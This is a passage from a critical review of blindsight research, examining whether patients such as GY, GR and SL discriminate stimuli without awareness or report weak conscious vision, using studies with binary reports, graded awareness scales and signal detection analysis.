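These reasons are all plausible, but hardly anyone has measured them separately, and each should produce a different pattern of denials. Boredom should make denials more common late in a session. A fixed belief that one is blind should produce denials for every kind of stimulus, yet GY readily reported awareness of fast, high-contrast ones. The character of the experience best explains that difference, because those stimuli should produce the clearest impressions. The case is stronger if it relies mainly on that explanation, since adding more possible reasons makes it easier to explain away any denial.

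Weiskrantz simply answered that he trusted his patients' reports. Phillips replies that reports are normally good evidence about experience, but so is the ability to tell stimuli apart. The two usually agree, but in blindsight they conflict, and he argues that it would be arbitrary to assume the reports are the reliable ones. The brain damage doesn't show who is right either, because an injury to V1 could have removed experience or only degraded it. Theories about which brain areas produce consciousness may not settle the question, because some of them rely on blindsight as evidence. Even the philosopher Ned Block, who believes in unconscious perception, says in Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception* that he finds other evidence for it more convincing, partly because brain damage makes patients' responses hard to interpret.

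### Is conscious vision the default?

Everyone already accepts that people have conscious visual signals and apply criteria when they report them. If those two things can explain blindsight, there is no need to posit an unconscious signal. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers should therefore start by assuming that conscious perception alone explains the evidence, and that those who believe in unconscious perception bear the burden of proof.

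He adds that this assumption has a good record in healthy people. Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau showed people masks in two intervals, one of which also contained a tilted striped patch. Participants judged the tilt in both intervals and bet on one of the judgements. As soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, they could also bet better than chance, so there was no sign of correct answers without awareness. Phillips has doubts about how the betting task worked, but thinks the result fits many others in which detecting a stimulus and identifying it draw on the same signal. Lau still considers blindsight a genuine exception.

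The philosophers Berger and Mylopoulos reply in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception* that conscious perception should not be treated as the default hypothesis. If the default is whatever most people in the field accept, then unconscious perception has the better claim, since textbooks teach it and several theories of consciousness try to explain how it differs from conscious perception. If the default is the simpler theory, they deny that theirs is more complicated, because a single perceptual process can become conscious on some occasions and not on others. And if the default is the view that stands until someone disproves it, they think no hypothesis deserves that status. Both hypotheses can fit most of the existing data, so that data supports neither of them.

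They also offer a rival explanation of Peters and Lau's result. Participants might perceive the patch unconsciously and then bet on the basis of a conscious but non-visual hunch that it was there. Phillips objects that this explanation adds an unconscious perception, a hunch and a tendency to mistake one for the other, when a weak experience would be enough. He seems right on that particular comparison.

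Berger and Mylopoulos have the better argument on the general question. Simplicity is a reason to choose between theories that explain the evidence equally well, and it is still disputed whether these two do. The rival view is also only slightly less simple if it needs just a perceptual criterion and not a second signal. Phillips replies that even this adds a second kind of criterion, and that changes in wording and motive are much more likely to affect what patients say than what they experience. The second point is stronger because it is based on the patients' behaviour. Michel and Lau answer that some criterion effects may be perceptual, in which case a shift in the criterion would not by itself show that the experience was there all along.

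### What would refute the view

If one signal underlies both kinds of task, as the hypothesis says, a patient's forced-choice accuracy should predict how well they detect spots in a yes/no task. In the worked example, 86% correct in forced choice means a d′ of 1.5. If the patient relaxed their criterion until they said "yes" on 23% of blank trials, they should say "yes" on about 77% of trials with a spot. If they said "yes" on only 23% of those too, the signal that guided their choices would not be reaching their reports, and caution could not explain why. GY's results with stationary patterns give some support to this second possibility, although Phillips attributes them to a criterion that shifts from trial to trial.

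A graded scale offers a more direct test. A patient who had practised with the scale, had no reason to hold back and used its lower steps freely might still choose "no experience" on many trials. If that patient repeatedly scored well above chance on those trials, Phillips would have to say that they had overlooked an experience even after learning to look for faint ones. He could still say this, but his explanation of the denials would have lost most of its support. It would be similarly damaging if patients could reliably discriminate a type of stimulus but never reported experiencing it, whatever the question. Phillips says there is no evidence of such a stimulus.

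The claim that the signal is conscious would be harder to refute. Even if one signal explains all of a patient's answers and a more permissive question produces more reports, a defender of unconscious vision can say that the question lowered a perceptual criterion or that the patient was reporting a hunch. Berger and Mylopoulos would be more inclined to accept the conscious reading if people still reported the stimuli in a task that excluded both bias and hunches, but they do not describe such a task. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* is more pessimistic, concluding that improved measurements will not resolve the dispute over blindsight unless researchers first agree on how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness.

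## Two patients tested with a graded awareness scale

Overgaard and colleagues were the first to use the PAS with a blindsight patient, GR, and Mazzi and colleagues later used it with SL. Each patient did a visual task with binary report and then nearly the same task with the PAS. Both groups concluded that what had looked like type 1 blindsight was weak conscious vision. Defenders of the degraded-vision view often cite the two patients together, which makes their results seem more alike than they are. Neither patient produced enough of the trials that are most important to the argument.

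### GR with binary report

The researchers first mapped GR's blind field by flashing letters three times at each of 50 places on a screen. GR pressed a key whenever she saw something. She missed almost all the letters in the upper right quarter. The analysis of the later experiments covers the 11 places in that quarter where she responded once or not at all, and a matching region in the upper left.

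In the binary experiment, a white triangle, circle or square appeared for 60, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds, followed by a mask. GR reported whether she had consciously seen it and chose which of the three it was. One figure appeared at each location for each duration, giving 33 trials in the blind field and 33 in the intact field.

| GR's report | Correct in the intact field | Correct in the blind field |
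| --- | --- | --- |
| "Seen" | 27 of 27 | 6 of 7 |
| "Not seen" | 2 of 6 | 12 of 26 |

In the intact field, GR's reports of seeing predicted her accuracy very well. In the blind field, Overgaard and colleagues found no significant relationship between her reports and her accuracy (p = 0.1, Fisher's exact test). She was right about nearly half of the figures she said she had not seen, compared with the third expected from guessing among three options. They concluded that she had blindsight.

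The evidence for unconscious vision was thin. Someone who guessed on all 26 "not seen" trials would get 12 or more right about 12% of the time, and GR would have needed 14 to meet the usual 5% standard. Her total of 18 out of 33 is harder to explain by luck (p is about 0.01), but it includes the seven figures she reported seeing. Overgaard and Mogensen later wrote that GR did better than chance in the blind quadrant. That is true of the 33 trials taken together, but it has not been shown for the 26 that matter for unconscious vision.

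The finding that awareness and accuracy were unrelated is just as fragile. GR was right on 86% of the "seen" trials and 46% of the others, a difference in the direction expected if awareness helped. If she had identified the one "seen" figure she got wrong, the same test would have given a p of about 0.013 and led to the opposite conclusion.

### GR with the graded scale

The PAS experiment used the same kinds of figures, the same places and the same durations. GR had many practice sessions beforehand and discussed with the experimenters how best to describe her experiences. She said the scale matched her experiences better than the binary question had. Brogaard and Gatzia reprint the full counts.

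| GR's rating | Correct in the intact field | Correct in the blind field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear image | 21 of 21 | 7 of 7 |
| Almost clear image | 8 of 9 | 8 of 11 |
| Weak glimpse | 1 of 3 | 3 of 12 |
| Not seen | No such ratings | 0 of 3 |

GR now reported some experience on 30 of the 33 blind-field trials, up from 7. In both fields, the clearer she said the image was, the more often she was right (p < 0.002 for the blind field).

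GR's total in the blind field was 18 out of 33, the same as before. Her injury was recent and the PAS experiment came second, so her vision might have improved through recovery or practice, but either should have raised her score. Her reports seem to have changed while her ability stayed the same, though the match could be partly luck because totals from samples this small vary a lot.

GR's above-chance accuracy came from trials where she called the image clear or almost clear, on which she was right 15 times out of 18. When she reported a weak glimpse, she was right 3 times out of 12, slightly below chance. Overgaard and Mogensen say her accuracy went with "vague yet conscious vision", but "vague" seems the wrong word for these results. She was reporting fairly good images of figures in a region where she was supposed to be blind, rather than making good guesses from weak glimpses.

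The region may not have been completely blind. Mazzi, Savazzi and Silvanto (2017), in *On the "blindness" of blindsight*, point out that the damage to GR's V1 was incomplete, and surviving V1 could have given her patches of fairly ordinary sight. She may also have moved her eyes. People can shift their gaze in about a fifth of a second, so she had time to look towards the figure on the 500- and 1,000-millisecond trials, which made up two-thirds of the total. Overgaard and colleagues mention eye movements as one possible reason for two stray responses at the edge of the blind field, but they describe no eye tracking. They found no significant effect of duration in the binary experiment, which counts a little against eye movements, but with 11 blind-field trials at each duration, only a very large effect would have been significant.

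### Turning four steps back into two

To explain why the two methods gave such different results, the researchers converted GR's PAS ratings to binary ones by choosing a cutoff between two steps of the scale and counting every rating above it as "aware". The table shows the blind-field results for each possible cutoff. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. Those in the first and third rows are reported in the study, and the other two were calculated from the counts.

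| Where the line falls | Correct when "aware" | Correct when "unaware" | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original binary report | 6 of 7 | 12 of 26 | 0.1 |
| PAS, below "clear" | 7 of 7 | 11 of 26 | 0.009 |
| PAS, below "almost clear" | 15 of 18 | 3 of 15 | 0.0004 |
| PAS, below "weak glimpse" | 18 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0.08 |

If only "clear" ratings count as "seen", the ratings split 7 to 26, as the binary reports did, and accuracy is nearly the same. Overgaard and colleagues infer that GR had been saying "seen" only when an image was clear. This would also explain her correct "unseen" answers. In the PAS experiment, 8 of her 11 correct answers below "clear" came with an almost clear image. A binary question would have hidden this by grouping those trials with ones where she reported only a glimpse or nothing at all.

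This explanation may well be right, but it compares totals from two separate experiments. Nobody asked GR both questions about the same figure, so the seven "seen" trials need not have resembled the seven "clear" ones. The explanation also fits the results from her intact field less well. She said "seen" 27 times there, but called only 21 images clear and 9 almost clear, so "seen" must have included some almost clear images. Perhaps she applied a stricter standard on the blind side, as Phillips would expect, but the numbers are too small to tell.

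The last comparison in the table is the relevant one for type 1 blindsight, but it has only three trials on one side. Dividing the ratings just below "almost clear" gives the smallest p-value, but doesn't test whether GR could discriminate stimuli she did not experience at all. A pure guesser would get all three trials wrong 30% of the time. Someone with 46% accuracy, which was GR's score on "not seen" trials in the binary experiment, would still miss all three about one time in six. The PAS experiment therefore did not show that GR's accuracy fell to chance when she experienced nothing, because she rarely reported having no experience.

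GR's results still give the degraded-vision view some support. She looked like a case of type 1 blindsight when asked one question, but reported experience on nine trials out of ten when asked another. However, the evidence for her unconscious vision was weak to begin with, so hers is not a case in which researchers first established unconscious discrimination and then explained it away.

### Other explanations of GR's ratings

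Mazzi and colleagues object to the way the experiment mixed easy and hard trials. GR's "seen" responses may have come mainly from long presentations at better-preserved places, and her "unseen" responses from short presentations at worse ones. Awareness and accuracy would then correlate even if they depended on separate processes, because both improve with longer presentations. With one trial for each combination of place and duration, the data cannot show whether the two depend on the same process or only improve under the same conditions.

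GR's experiments also had no blank trials, so they can't show how often GR would have reported an experience when there was no stimulus. Reports of experience in the blind field rose from 7 to 30, and some of that rise may have occurred because GR became more willing to say "weak glimpse" after long discussion of what the term means. The clear and almost clear ratings are more reliable evidence of experience because they coincided with correct answers.

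However, the order of the questions may have strengthened that link. According to the methods section, GR answered the awareness question before choosing a figure in the binary experiment, but after choosing one in the later PAS experiment. A person who has just named a figure can let her confidence in that answer influence her awareness rating. The study's explanation of "almost clear image" as "I think I know what was shown" makes this more likely.

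Brogaard and Gatzia have a different objection. They think GR noticed the figures through a feeling of something moving, which, as with GY and colour, they don't count as seeing. This explains the 12 weak glimpses reasonably well, but it is much less convincing for the 18 trials with a clear or almost clear image, in which GR was reporting something about the figure and was usually right.

### SL with binary report

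The study of SL avoided several of these problems. She had lost all of her left V1. Functional imaging found no activity there when she looked at visual stimuli, and magnetic stimulation over the area, which can make people see flashes of light, produced none. Every stimulus appeared at the same place in her blind field for 72 milliseconds, too briefly for her to shift her gaze to it, while an infrared camera monitored her eyes.

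She judged five features on five different days, with 320 trials for each: whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, whether a patch was red or green, whether a disc was light or dark grey, whether a striped pattern (a grating) was moving up or down, and whether a single bar was moving up or down. After each choice, she said whether she had perceived the feature or guessed. She knew that a stimulus would appear on every trial.

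| Feature | Trials "guessed" | Correct when "guessed" | p (one-tailed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orientation | 98.8% | 56.9% | < 0.01 |
| Colour | 99.4% | 60.4% | < 0.001 |
| Contrast (light or dark) | 56.3% | 61.0% | < 0.005 |
| Direction of gratings | 98.4% | 53.3% | 0.13 |
| Direction of bars | 90.0% | 55.3% | < 0.05 |

SL performed above chance on four of the five features while saying she was guessing. This is better evidence of type 1 blindsight than any of GR's results, at least by the usual standard. The result for bars is the least certain, because with five tests there is a fair chance that one will come out positive by luck.

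The effects are small, though. A person who knew the answer on one trial in seven and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. If SL had a usable conscious impression on that many orientation trials but still called them guesses, the result could be explained without unconscious vision. The PAS experiment was designed to detect such impressions.

The results for contrast were different from the start. SL said she had perceived whether the disc was light or dark on 44% of trials, and she was right on 76% of those.

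### SL with the graded scale

For the second experiment, Mazzi and colleagues kept the original stimuli and added two kinds of trial. One fifth of the trials were blank, and SL knew this. Another two-fifths used harder versions of the stimuli, such as much finer stripes or nearly identical colours. The researchers intended these as a control on which even healthy people would have to guess. Ten healthy volunteers did perform at chance on three of the five features, but not on contrast or bars. SL now did 800 trials per feature in her blind field, 320 of them with the original stimuli.

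The next table covers those original stimuli. Each cell gives the share of trials that received the rating, followed by SL's accuracy on those trials. The last column shows how often she reported any experience when the screen was blank. She never used the highest rating, "clear experience".

| Feature | No experience | Brief glimpse | Almost clear | Any experience on blanks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
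| Orientation | 39.5%; 55.1% correct | 60.5%; 53.3% correct | Never | 1.3% |
| Colour | 41.6%; 50.2% correct | 58.4%; 51.2% correct | Never | 5.6% |
| Contrast | 0.9%; too few to analyse | 45.3%; 65.5% correct | 53.8%; 76.8% correct | 30.0% |
| Direction of gratings | 59.6%; 52.8% correct | 39.5%; 48.4% correct | 0.9%; too few to analyse | 19.4% |
| Direction of bars | 33.3%; 47.4% correct | 66.7%; 50.6% correct | Never | 3.1% |

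SL reported awareness on an average of 65% of trials across the five features, compared with 11% when her reports were binary. When she reported no experience, she did no better than chance on any feature with enough trials to test. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that her earlier successes had depended on conscious vision.

The results for contrast fit that conclusion well. SL's overall accuracy hardly changed between the experiments, at about 67% with binary report and 71% with the PAS. The trials she had called guesses (56% of the total, 61% correct) resemble those she now called brief glimpses (45%, 66% correct), and the trials she had called seen resemble those she now called almost clear. She seems to have seen the discs much as before but had more precise words to describe them.

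The explanation fails for the other four features. If SL had been using faint glimpses to judge orientation or colour in the first experiment, her answers in the second should have been above chance when she reported a "brief glimpse". They were not above chance at any step of the scale. Taking the printed percentages at face value, her accuracy on these four features was about 56.5% on "guessed" trials in the first experiment and 51% on all trials with the same stimuli in the second. A drop that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. In the second experiment, she scored about 52% when she reported no experience and 51% when she reported a glimpse.

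Something other than the rating scale may have lowered her performance. She did two and a half times as many trials per feature, and most of them had either nothing to see or almost no difference to detect, which could have discouraged her. Judging the clarity of each experience may also have taken attention away from the stimulus. Or the first experiment may have overestimated a very small ability. These are guesses, but any of them would explain why the blindsight disappeared without showing that it had been conscious.

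The tests at "no experience" also had less statistical power than the earlier ones, because splitting the trials by rating left fewer in each group. SL scored 55.1% on the roughly 126 orientation trials where she reported no experience, close to her original 56.9%. Even if her true accuracy had still been 56.9%, a test on that few trials would probably have failed to distinguish it from chance.

SL clearly performed above chance for contrast, but she gave only three "no experience" ratings. For the other features, she gave plenty of "no experience" ratings but performed at chance whether or not she reported a glimpse. No feature therefore allows the decisive comparison between good performance with a faint experience and chance performance without one. The best evidence for the degraded-vision view is that her accuracy for contrast rose from 65.5% with a glimpse to 76.8% with an almost clear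 experience, but both ratings indicate some awareness.

### What SL's glimpses were glimpses of

Michel and Lau object that Phillips cites SL as evidence that awareness goes with performance, even though SL performed at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported awareness more than half of the time. The data support their objection, since she reported some experience on about 57% of trials across those four tasks, although the figure for gratings alone was 40%.

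The blank trials are the most useful addition to the experiment, and they show that her glimpses usually had a real cause. In the orientation task, she reported a glimpse on 60.5% of trials with stripes and 1.3% of trials without. That gives a detection d′ of 2.5, a strong signal. Detection was weakest for gratings, with a d′ of 0.6. The value for bars is uncertain, since the paper gives 1.3 but its percentages imply about 2.3.

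Phillips (2020), in *Making sense of blindsense*, suggests that the lower steps of a graded scale work like more liberal criteria, and SL's detection results fit this. He also notes that people can be certain that something is there without being able to tell which of two things it is, which is almost the definition of a brief glimpse. This is a fair defence of SL's reports, but it means accepting Michel and Lau's main point, that such a glimpse did not help her judge orientation, colour or direction.

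The results with the harder stimuli support the same conclusion. The original red and green patches were as bright as the background, and SL reported a glimpse of them on 58% of trials. The harder patches were almost the same colour as each other but more than fifty times darker than the background. She reported a glimpse of these on 92% of trials, but her accuracy stayed at chance. She apparently noticed a dark patch regardless of its colour.

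Mazzi and colleagues misread the sign of c in their signal detection analysis. They report positive values for every feature except contrast and conclude that SL was biased towards saying she had seen something, but by the usual convention a positive c means a bias against saying so. Her responses confirm this. In the orientation task, she missed about 40% of the stimuli and almost never reported seeing something on blank trials. For contrast, where they describe a bias against reporting, she claimed some experience on 30% of blanks. The correct reading supports the degraded-vision view, because it shows that SL remained cautious about most features even with a scale that let her report the faintest glimpse.

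The paper's ratings for the harder gratings also add up to only 91%, and some p-values do not match the percentages next to them. For instance, 50.2% correct on roughly 133 colour trials should give a p of about 0.5, but the paper reports 0.177. Averaging the percentages over blocks of trials might explain this mismatch. These discrepancies do not affect the large differences between stimuli and blanks, but the estimates of a few percentage points above chance are less secure than their decimal places suggest.

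In their 2017 review, Mazzi and colleagues call SL perhaps the most convincing case of visual experience after complete loss of V1 on one side. They add that she was always aware of the stimuli she detected in the PAS experiment, but this had to be true because the experiment counted a stimulus as detected only if she rated it above "no experience". They also mention a later, more helpful finding that a brain response called the visual awareness negativity accompanied SL's conscious experiences in the blind field. This makes it more likely that her glimpses were visual and not just hunches, though researchers link that response to awareness based largely on what people report.

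### A different question as well as a different scale

Both studies were meant to compare a scale with two answers to a scale with four, but in SL's case the question changed too. In the first experiment, she said whether she had perceived the stimulus's feature or had guessed it. In the second, she rated how clear her visual experience was. Suppose she faintly saw something but couldn't tell whether its stripes were vertical or horizontal. She could have honestly answered "guessed" in the first experiment and "brief glimpse" in the second without changing her criterion.

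This may account for much of the jump from 11% to 65%. It fits the four features on which SL reported many glimpses but couldn't make the judgement. It also fits contrast, the only feature she could often judge and the only one she had often claimed to perceive under binary report. Phillips cites SL as evidence that the threshold for acknowledging awareness depends on how researchers measure awareness. SL's results show that her reports depended on the method, but they don't show that the extra steps caused the difference.

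The blank trials in the second experiment may also have mattered, because SL had to ask herself whether anything was there. In the first experiment, she knew that something would appear every time. She also had a training session in which the experimenters kept stopping to discuss what her ratings meant.

GR's study is cleaner in this respect because both questions she was asked were about seeing the figure, although she too had long discussions about the scale before using it. Researchers could separate the effects of wording and number of steps in SL by asking her two further questions about the same stimuli: a yes-or-no question about whether she had any visual experience at all, and a four-step question about how clearly she perceived the feature. If, on orientation trials, she said "yes" to the first question about 60% of the time and chose the bottom step on the second nearly every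 time, the number of steps would have had very little to do with her change of answer.

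## What other patients, scales and wordings show

SL's results don't show whether her reports changed because of the extra steps or the new question. Experiments with other patients help to separate the two, because some changed the wording but kept two possible answers, while others added steps. But many of these experiments tested the same patient, GY, so they involve fewer people than you would expect from the number of papers.

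### "Seeing" and "being aware"

Stoerig and Barth (2001), in *Low-level phenomenal vision despite unilateral destruction of primary visual cortex*, mapped GY's blind field twice with the same spot of light, which was 32 times as bright as the background and lasted a fifth of a second. They first told him to "press when you see something", and he gave almost no responses in the blind half. When they changed the instruction to "press when you are aware of something", his responses extended well into it.

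Phillips recounts that Weiskrantz had noticed the same thing in EY. EY seemed densely blind on one side when he had to report seeing a light as it came into his field, but his field was "practically full" when he only had to report being "aware" of something. Both patients had two options under either wording, so changing the question can bring out reports of awareness without adding steps to the scale.

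GY might have become more willing to press without sensing anything more. The shutter clicked with every flash, so he could have pressed whenever he heard a click. Stoerig and Barth included some trials with a click but no light, which they describe as "low at <10%". If they mean that GY pressed on fewer than 10% of those trials, greater willingness to press explains little of the change. If they mean that those trials made up less than 10% of the total, his false-alarm rate is unknown. Light from the bright spot could also have scattered into the intact field, especially from points near the midline. Stoerig and Barth describe no control for scatter in the mapping test, although they cite other work in which GY was aware of stimuli that produced no detectable scatter.

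The awareness GY reported may also not have been visual, since he has always been reluctant to call it seeing. Stoerig and Barth consider whether years of practice had taught him to know when something happens in his blind field without having any visual sensation.

Phillips cites an observation by ffytche and Zeki that GY first described his experiences in visual terms and only later began to speak of a "feeling". He may have picked up the word from the researchers who studied him, or settled on it as more accurate. Either way, his refusal to say "see" is weak evidence about whether the experience is visual.

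But the change of wording does not explain all of GY's denials. Weiskrantz's commentary keys were at least as permissive as the word "aware", and GY still used them to deny any experience of many spots whose direction he judged well. The perimetry results show that a map based on the word "see" overstates how much of the field lacks all awareness, but not that awareness accompanies every correct answer.

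### Telling GY where to look

Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1997) raised GY's awareness reports without changing the question or the stimulus. A black circle flashed three times in one of two 600-millisecond intervals, and GY had to say which one. In one condition, the experimenters told him where the circle would appear. According to Phillips, GY was then right on 98% of trials when the circle was 9 degrees from the centre of his gaze and on 97% when it was at 12 degrees. He reported awareness on 65% and 62% of those trials, and said that he was "seeing a lot".

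Phillips uses this result to show that GY sometimes reports conscious sight, against Weiskrantz's claim that blindsight never involves it. That seems right, but the same numbers also show how accurate GY could be without reporting awareness. Each point had 100 trials. At 9 degrees, he made two errors and reported no awareness on 35 trials. Even if both errors came from those 35, he was right on 33 of them, or 94%. The same reasoning for 12 degrees gives at least 35 out of 38, or 92%.

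A single signal with a cautious criterion would produce much the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence for unconscious vision than it looks. On the standard equations, 98% correct in two-interval forced choice means a d′ of about 2.9. Someone with that sensitivity and a criterion of 1.1 would report the circle on about 65% of trials and choose the right interval on about 95% of the others. GY's high score on "unaware" trials is therefore not evidence against the degraded-vision view. The unconscious-vision view already allows for reports of awareness with high-contrast stimuli, so his many such reports don't count much against it.

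The implied criterion of 1.1 is well below the 1.87 that GY showed in a different detection task. Phillips would expect this, since GY had less reason to doubt a faint impression when he knew where it should be. But knowing the place also lets a person attend to it, and attention might have strengthened GY's experience, not just made him more willing to report it.

### Six steps instead of two

If GY had been answering "no" when he had faint experiences, a graded scale should have revealed them. Sahraie, Weiskrantz and Barbur tried one in 1998, a decade before anyone gave the PAS to a blindsight patient. In *Awareness and confidence ratings in motion perception without geniculo-striate projection*, GY judged the direction of moving stimuli and rated his awareness, his confidence or both on a six-step scale. The awareness ratings gave results similar to those from a yes-or-no question, and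 GY still discriminated above chance both with and without reported awareness.

GY's unchanged reports are the clearest evidence against the idea that more steps always reveal more awareness. The two patients' binary questions may explain why SL's reports changed and GY's did not. GY's question already covered the slightest experience, so his "no" should have meant roughly what the bottom step of a good scale means. SL's question covered only a particular feature, so she may have had other experiences that she could not report. On this account, extra steps make much difference only when the binary question is too demanding.

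On that explanation, GY would have had some real cases of type 1 blindsight, unless he was still under-reporting his awareness at the bottom of the six-step scale. He might have been, because by 1998 he had spent years answering "no" to questions of this kind, and the habit could have persisted when he had more answers to choose from. Nobody had based the six steps on his own descriptions, the way Ramsøy and Overgaard later based the PAS on their participants' descriptions. Still, defenders of the degraded-vision view who cite GR and SL to show what graded scales reveal should also cite GY, for whom a graded scale revealed very little.

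### Blocks in which GY reported nothing

Zeki and ffytche ran a similar comparison with two possible answers and many more conditions. GY watched moving stimuli of various contrasts. On every trial, he judged which of two directions the stimulus moved in and reported whether he had been aware of it. According to Phillips, each block of 50 trials gave one percentage for accuracy and another for awareness.

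They compared the results with a simple model in which GY is right whenever he is aware and guesses the rest of the time. If he reports awareness on 20 of 50 trials, for example, he should get those 20 right and half of the other 30, for a total of 35, or 70%. Most blocks came close to the model. GY either reported no awareness and scored at chance, or reported awareness and scored correspondingly higher. But in a cluster of blocks, he reported no awareness and still did significantly better than chance.

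Phillips thinks the simplest explanation is that GY had weak conscious vision throughout and sometimes became very cautious. A constant level of caution would not be enough to explain the blocks in which he never said "yes". The patient in the worked example, who said "yes" to 13% of stimuli, would do so six or seven times on average in a block of 50, and the chance of never doing so is about one in a thousand. Either something made GY even stricter in those blocks, or he had nothing to report.

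Phillips again suggests boredom and GY's sense of what the experimenters expected as explanations. Mixing the conditions within each block would help show whether expectations were responsible.

*The Riddoch syndrome* reports brain scans in which V5, the motion area also called MT, was active whenever stimuli moved in GY's blind field, but less active when he discriminated without awareness than with it. Comparing individual aware and unaware trials gave the same result after a correction for the effects of motion. If boredom had only changed which key GY pressed, his visual response should have stayed the same. However, boredom also reduces attention, which can weaken the response, and the degraded-vision view predicts a weaker signal on trials that fall short of the criterion. The scans make it less likely that GY's reports were arbitrary, but they fit either view.

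Zeki and ffytche also found the reverse pattern, in which GY reported awareness but could not discriminate. They concluded that damage to V1 slightly weakens the normally close connection between awareness and discrimination, so that each can occur without the other. SL also seems to have shown awareness without discrimination when she glimpsed stripes but could not judge their tilt. A strict response criterion can explain discrimination without reported awareness, but not the reverse. Explaining the reverse also requires assuming that detecting a stimulus takes less information than identifying it, which is true in healthy people too.

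### Groups of patients

Nearly all of this evidence could reflect peculiarities of GY, so studies of several patients are valuable. Morland, Lê and colleagues, in *The Role of Spared Calcarine Cortex and Lateral Occipital Cortex*, tested seven people with hemianopia and an eighth, JP, who had a known region of sight within an otherwise blind half-field. They had to say which way a large striped pattern was drifting. In the blind field, GY scored 87%, RA 100% and JP 98%. The other five scored between 50% and 57%, no better than chance. The three who could do the task said they were aware of the pattern, and the other five said they were completely unaware of it.

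Phillips cites this as evidence that awareness goes with performance. It is, but it doesn't test the cases in dispute, because both sides expect patients to be aware of a stimulus like a large drifting pattern. The five patients who failed the task had no blindsight for the pattern, so their lack of awareness needs no explanation. The stimulus fell on a part of JP's visual field that still had some sight, and scans found activity in a surviving part of RA's V1. GY was therefore the only person in the group who managed the task with no sign of a working V1. Morland and colleagues point out that they did not test awareness formally, so nobody knows whether GY was aware on all of his correct trials or only most of them.

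GY may be unusual. In 2011, ffytche and Zeki described three patients, GN, FB and CG, none of whom showed type 1 blindsight. Phillips accepts that CG may have had undetected islands of V1, but GN and FB had lost all of V1 for the relevant part of the visual field. They nearly always said that they saw the stimuli, and they could draw them. From the published data, Phillips estimates a d′ of 1.8 and a criterion of 0.3 for GN, and 1.2 and 0.4 for FB. Their sensitivity was modest, but they were much less cautious than GY.

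This is good evidence that people can have conscious vision without V1, and that losing V1 doesn't by itself make someone deny having it. It helps less in interpreting GY, because GN and FB may have had the same kind of experience as he did and been readier to report it, or they may have consciously seen more than he did. They also answered "seen" so often that there are too few denials to show how well they could perform without awareness.

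### A scale with room for feelings

In *Dissociation between objective and subjective perceptual experiences* (2019), Clémentine Garric and colleagues studied a larger group with the five-level Sensation Awareness Scale, made for people with hemianopia. They used it because patients in clinics often say that they "feel" or "sense" something in the blind field, and the PAS has no step for an experience that is definite but not visual. Patients choose the lowest level if they saw nothing, and the second if they think they saw nothing but are not sure. The third level is "I felt something" and the fourth is "I saw something", while the highest is for a sight clear enough to identify.

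Garric and colleagues tested 17 patients and reported detailed profiles for eight. The screen showed an X, an O or nothing. In one task, patients said whether a letter had appeared, and in another they had to say whether it was an X or an O. They also rated their awareness on every trial. One patient, P2, could tell the letters apart although her ratings did not reliably differ between letters and blanks, and the researchers classified her as having type 1 blindsight. Three patients showed no ability of any kind. The remaining four gave ratings that distinguished letters from blanks but could not identify the letters, a combination the researchers called "blindsense". *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* adds that three of those four were also at chance when they had to say whether a letter was there.

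In his reply, Phillips objects that the five levels do not form a scale. "I felt something" does not lie between being unsure whether one saw anything and seeing something, since a patient could be certain of having felt something and also certain of having seen nothing. He also points out that the researchers scored the ratings by how well they separated letters from blanks, so what they call "subjective sensitivity" is a measure of detection. They also report no control for scattered light. These are serious problems for the label "blindsense". Derrien and colleagues, who include three members of the original team, accept that the concept is still debated and needs further confirmation.

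Phillips is less convincing about P2. He notes that she chose the second or third level on more than half of the trials with a letter, so she was not denying all awareness. He then leaves out the "felt something" ratings and finds that she chose "I am not sure" on 40% of correct trials but only 17% of incorrect ones. But he chose this comparison after seeing the data, and "I don't think that I saw anything, but I am not sure" expresses doubt more than it reports an experience. P2's results are weak evidence for either side, because her ability to tell the letters apart was barely statistically significant and her ratings fell just short of significance.

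P6 and P7 are more informative. In the first task, P7 never said that a letter was present, P6 said so once, and neither gave any false alarms. With so few "yes" answers, their d′ can't be estimated reliably, and their chance-level scores might reflect either no sensitivity or extreme caution. But their ratings on the awareness scale did distinguish letters from blanks. Phillips concludes that the scale's lower levels allowed them to use a more lenient criterion. This is some of the best evidence that GR and SL are not isolated cases, because both tasks used the same letters and blanks, and the blanks rule out a general tendency to claim more awareness.

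But P6 and P7 could not tell an X from an O. Like SL in four of her five tasks, they reported something but could not say what it was. Their results show that a binary question can miss awareness, but not that this awareness explains successful discrimination, because there was none.

P1 did worse than chance at naming the letters, so he could somehow tell them apart but tended to give the wrong name. Phillips suggests that X and O looked different to P1 but not in the way they look in ordinary sight, so he guessed wrongly which was which. If so, telling him after each trial whether he was right should quickly bring his score above chance. P1 chose a level above the lowest on 95% of trials with a letter and said "I saw something" on 20%, so he is not an example of vision without any reported awareness.

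### Glimpses on blank trials

Graded reports are only useful if the steps mean what researchers take them to mean. One reason for doubt is that people sometimes report a "brief glimpse" when the screen was blank. *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception* (Tagliabue, Mazzi and colleagues, 2016) tested this in 12 healthy people. Patches slightly lighter or darker than the background flashed at a contrast that each participant could detect about half the time. Participants said whether the patch was lighter or darker, then rated their experience on the PAS. Each also had 120 blank trials.

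The healthy group gave 92% of the blanks the lowest rating. Even if the other 8% were all rated as brief glimpses, the group reported glimpses only about a third as often on blanks as overall. Most of their glimpses therefore depended on a stimulus, and SL's ratings of blanks in the orientation task suggest the same for her. In the contrast task, however, she reported some experience on 30% of blanks, a much higher rate than the healthy group's, so there is more reason to doubt that her glimpses in that task depended on a stimulus.

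People who report a glimpse of a blank may have had a real visual experience. A strong enough fluctuation in the visual system might produce one without a stimulus, just as running water sometimes sounds like a phone. Researchers can't distinguish such an experience from a guess or a careless key press by ratings alone, but they might be able to using brain responses. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the visual awareness negativity, the response later seen with SL's reported experiences, grew steadily from the lowest step to the highest. However, they averaged only the blanks that people had rated at the lowest step, and the other blanks, about nine per person, were probably too few to average separately. An experiment with many more blanks could show whether glimpses reported on blanks produce the same response as glimpses of real stimuli.

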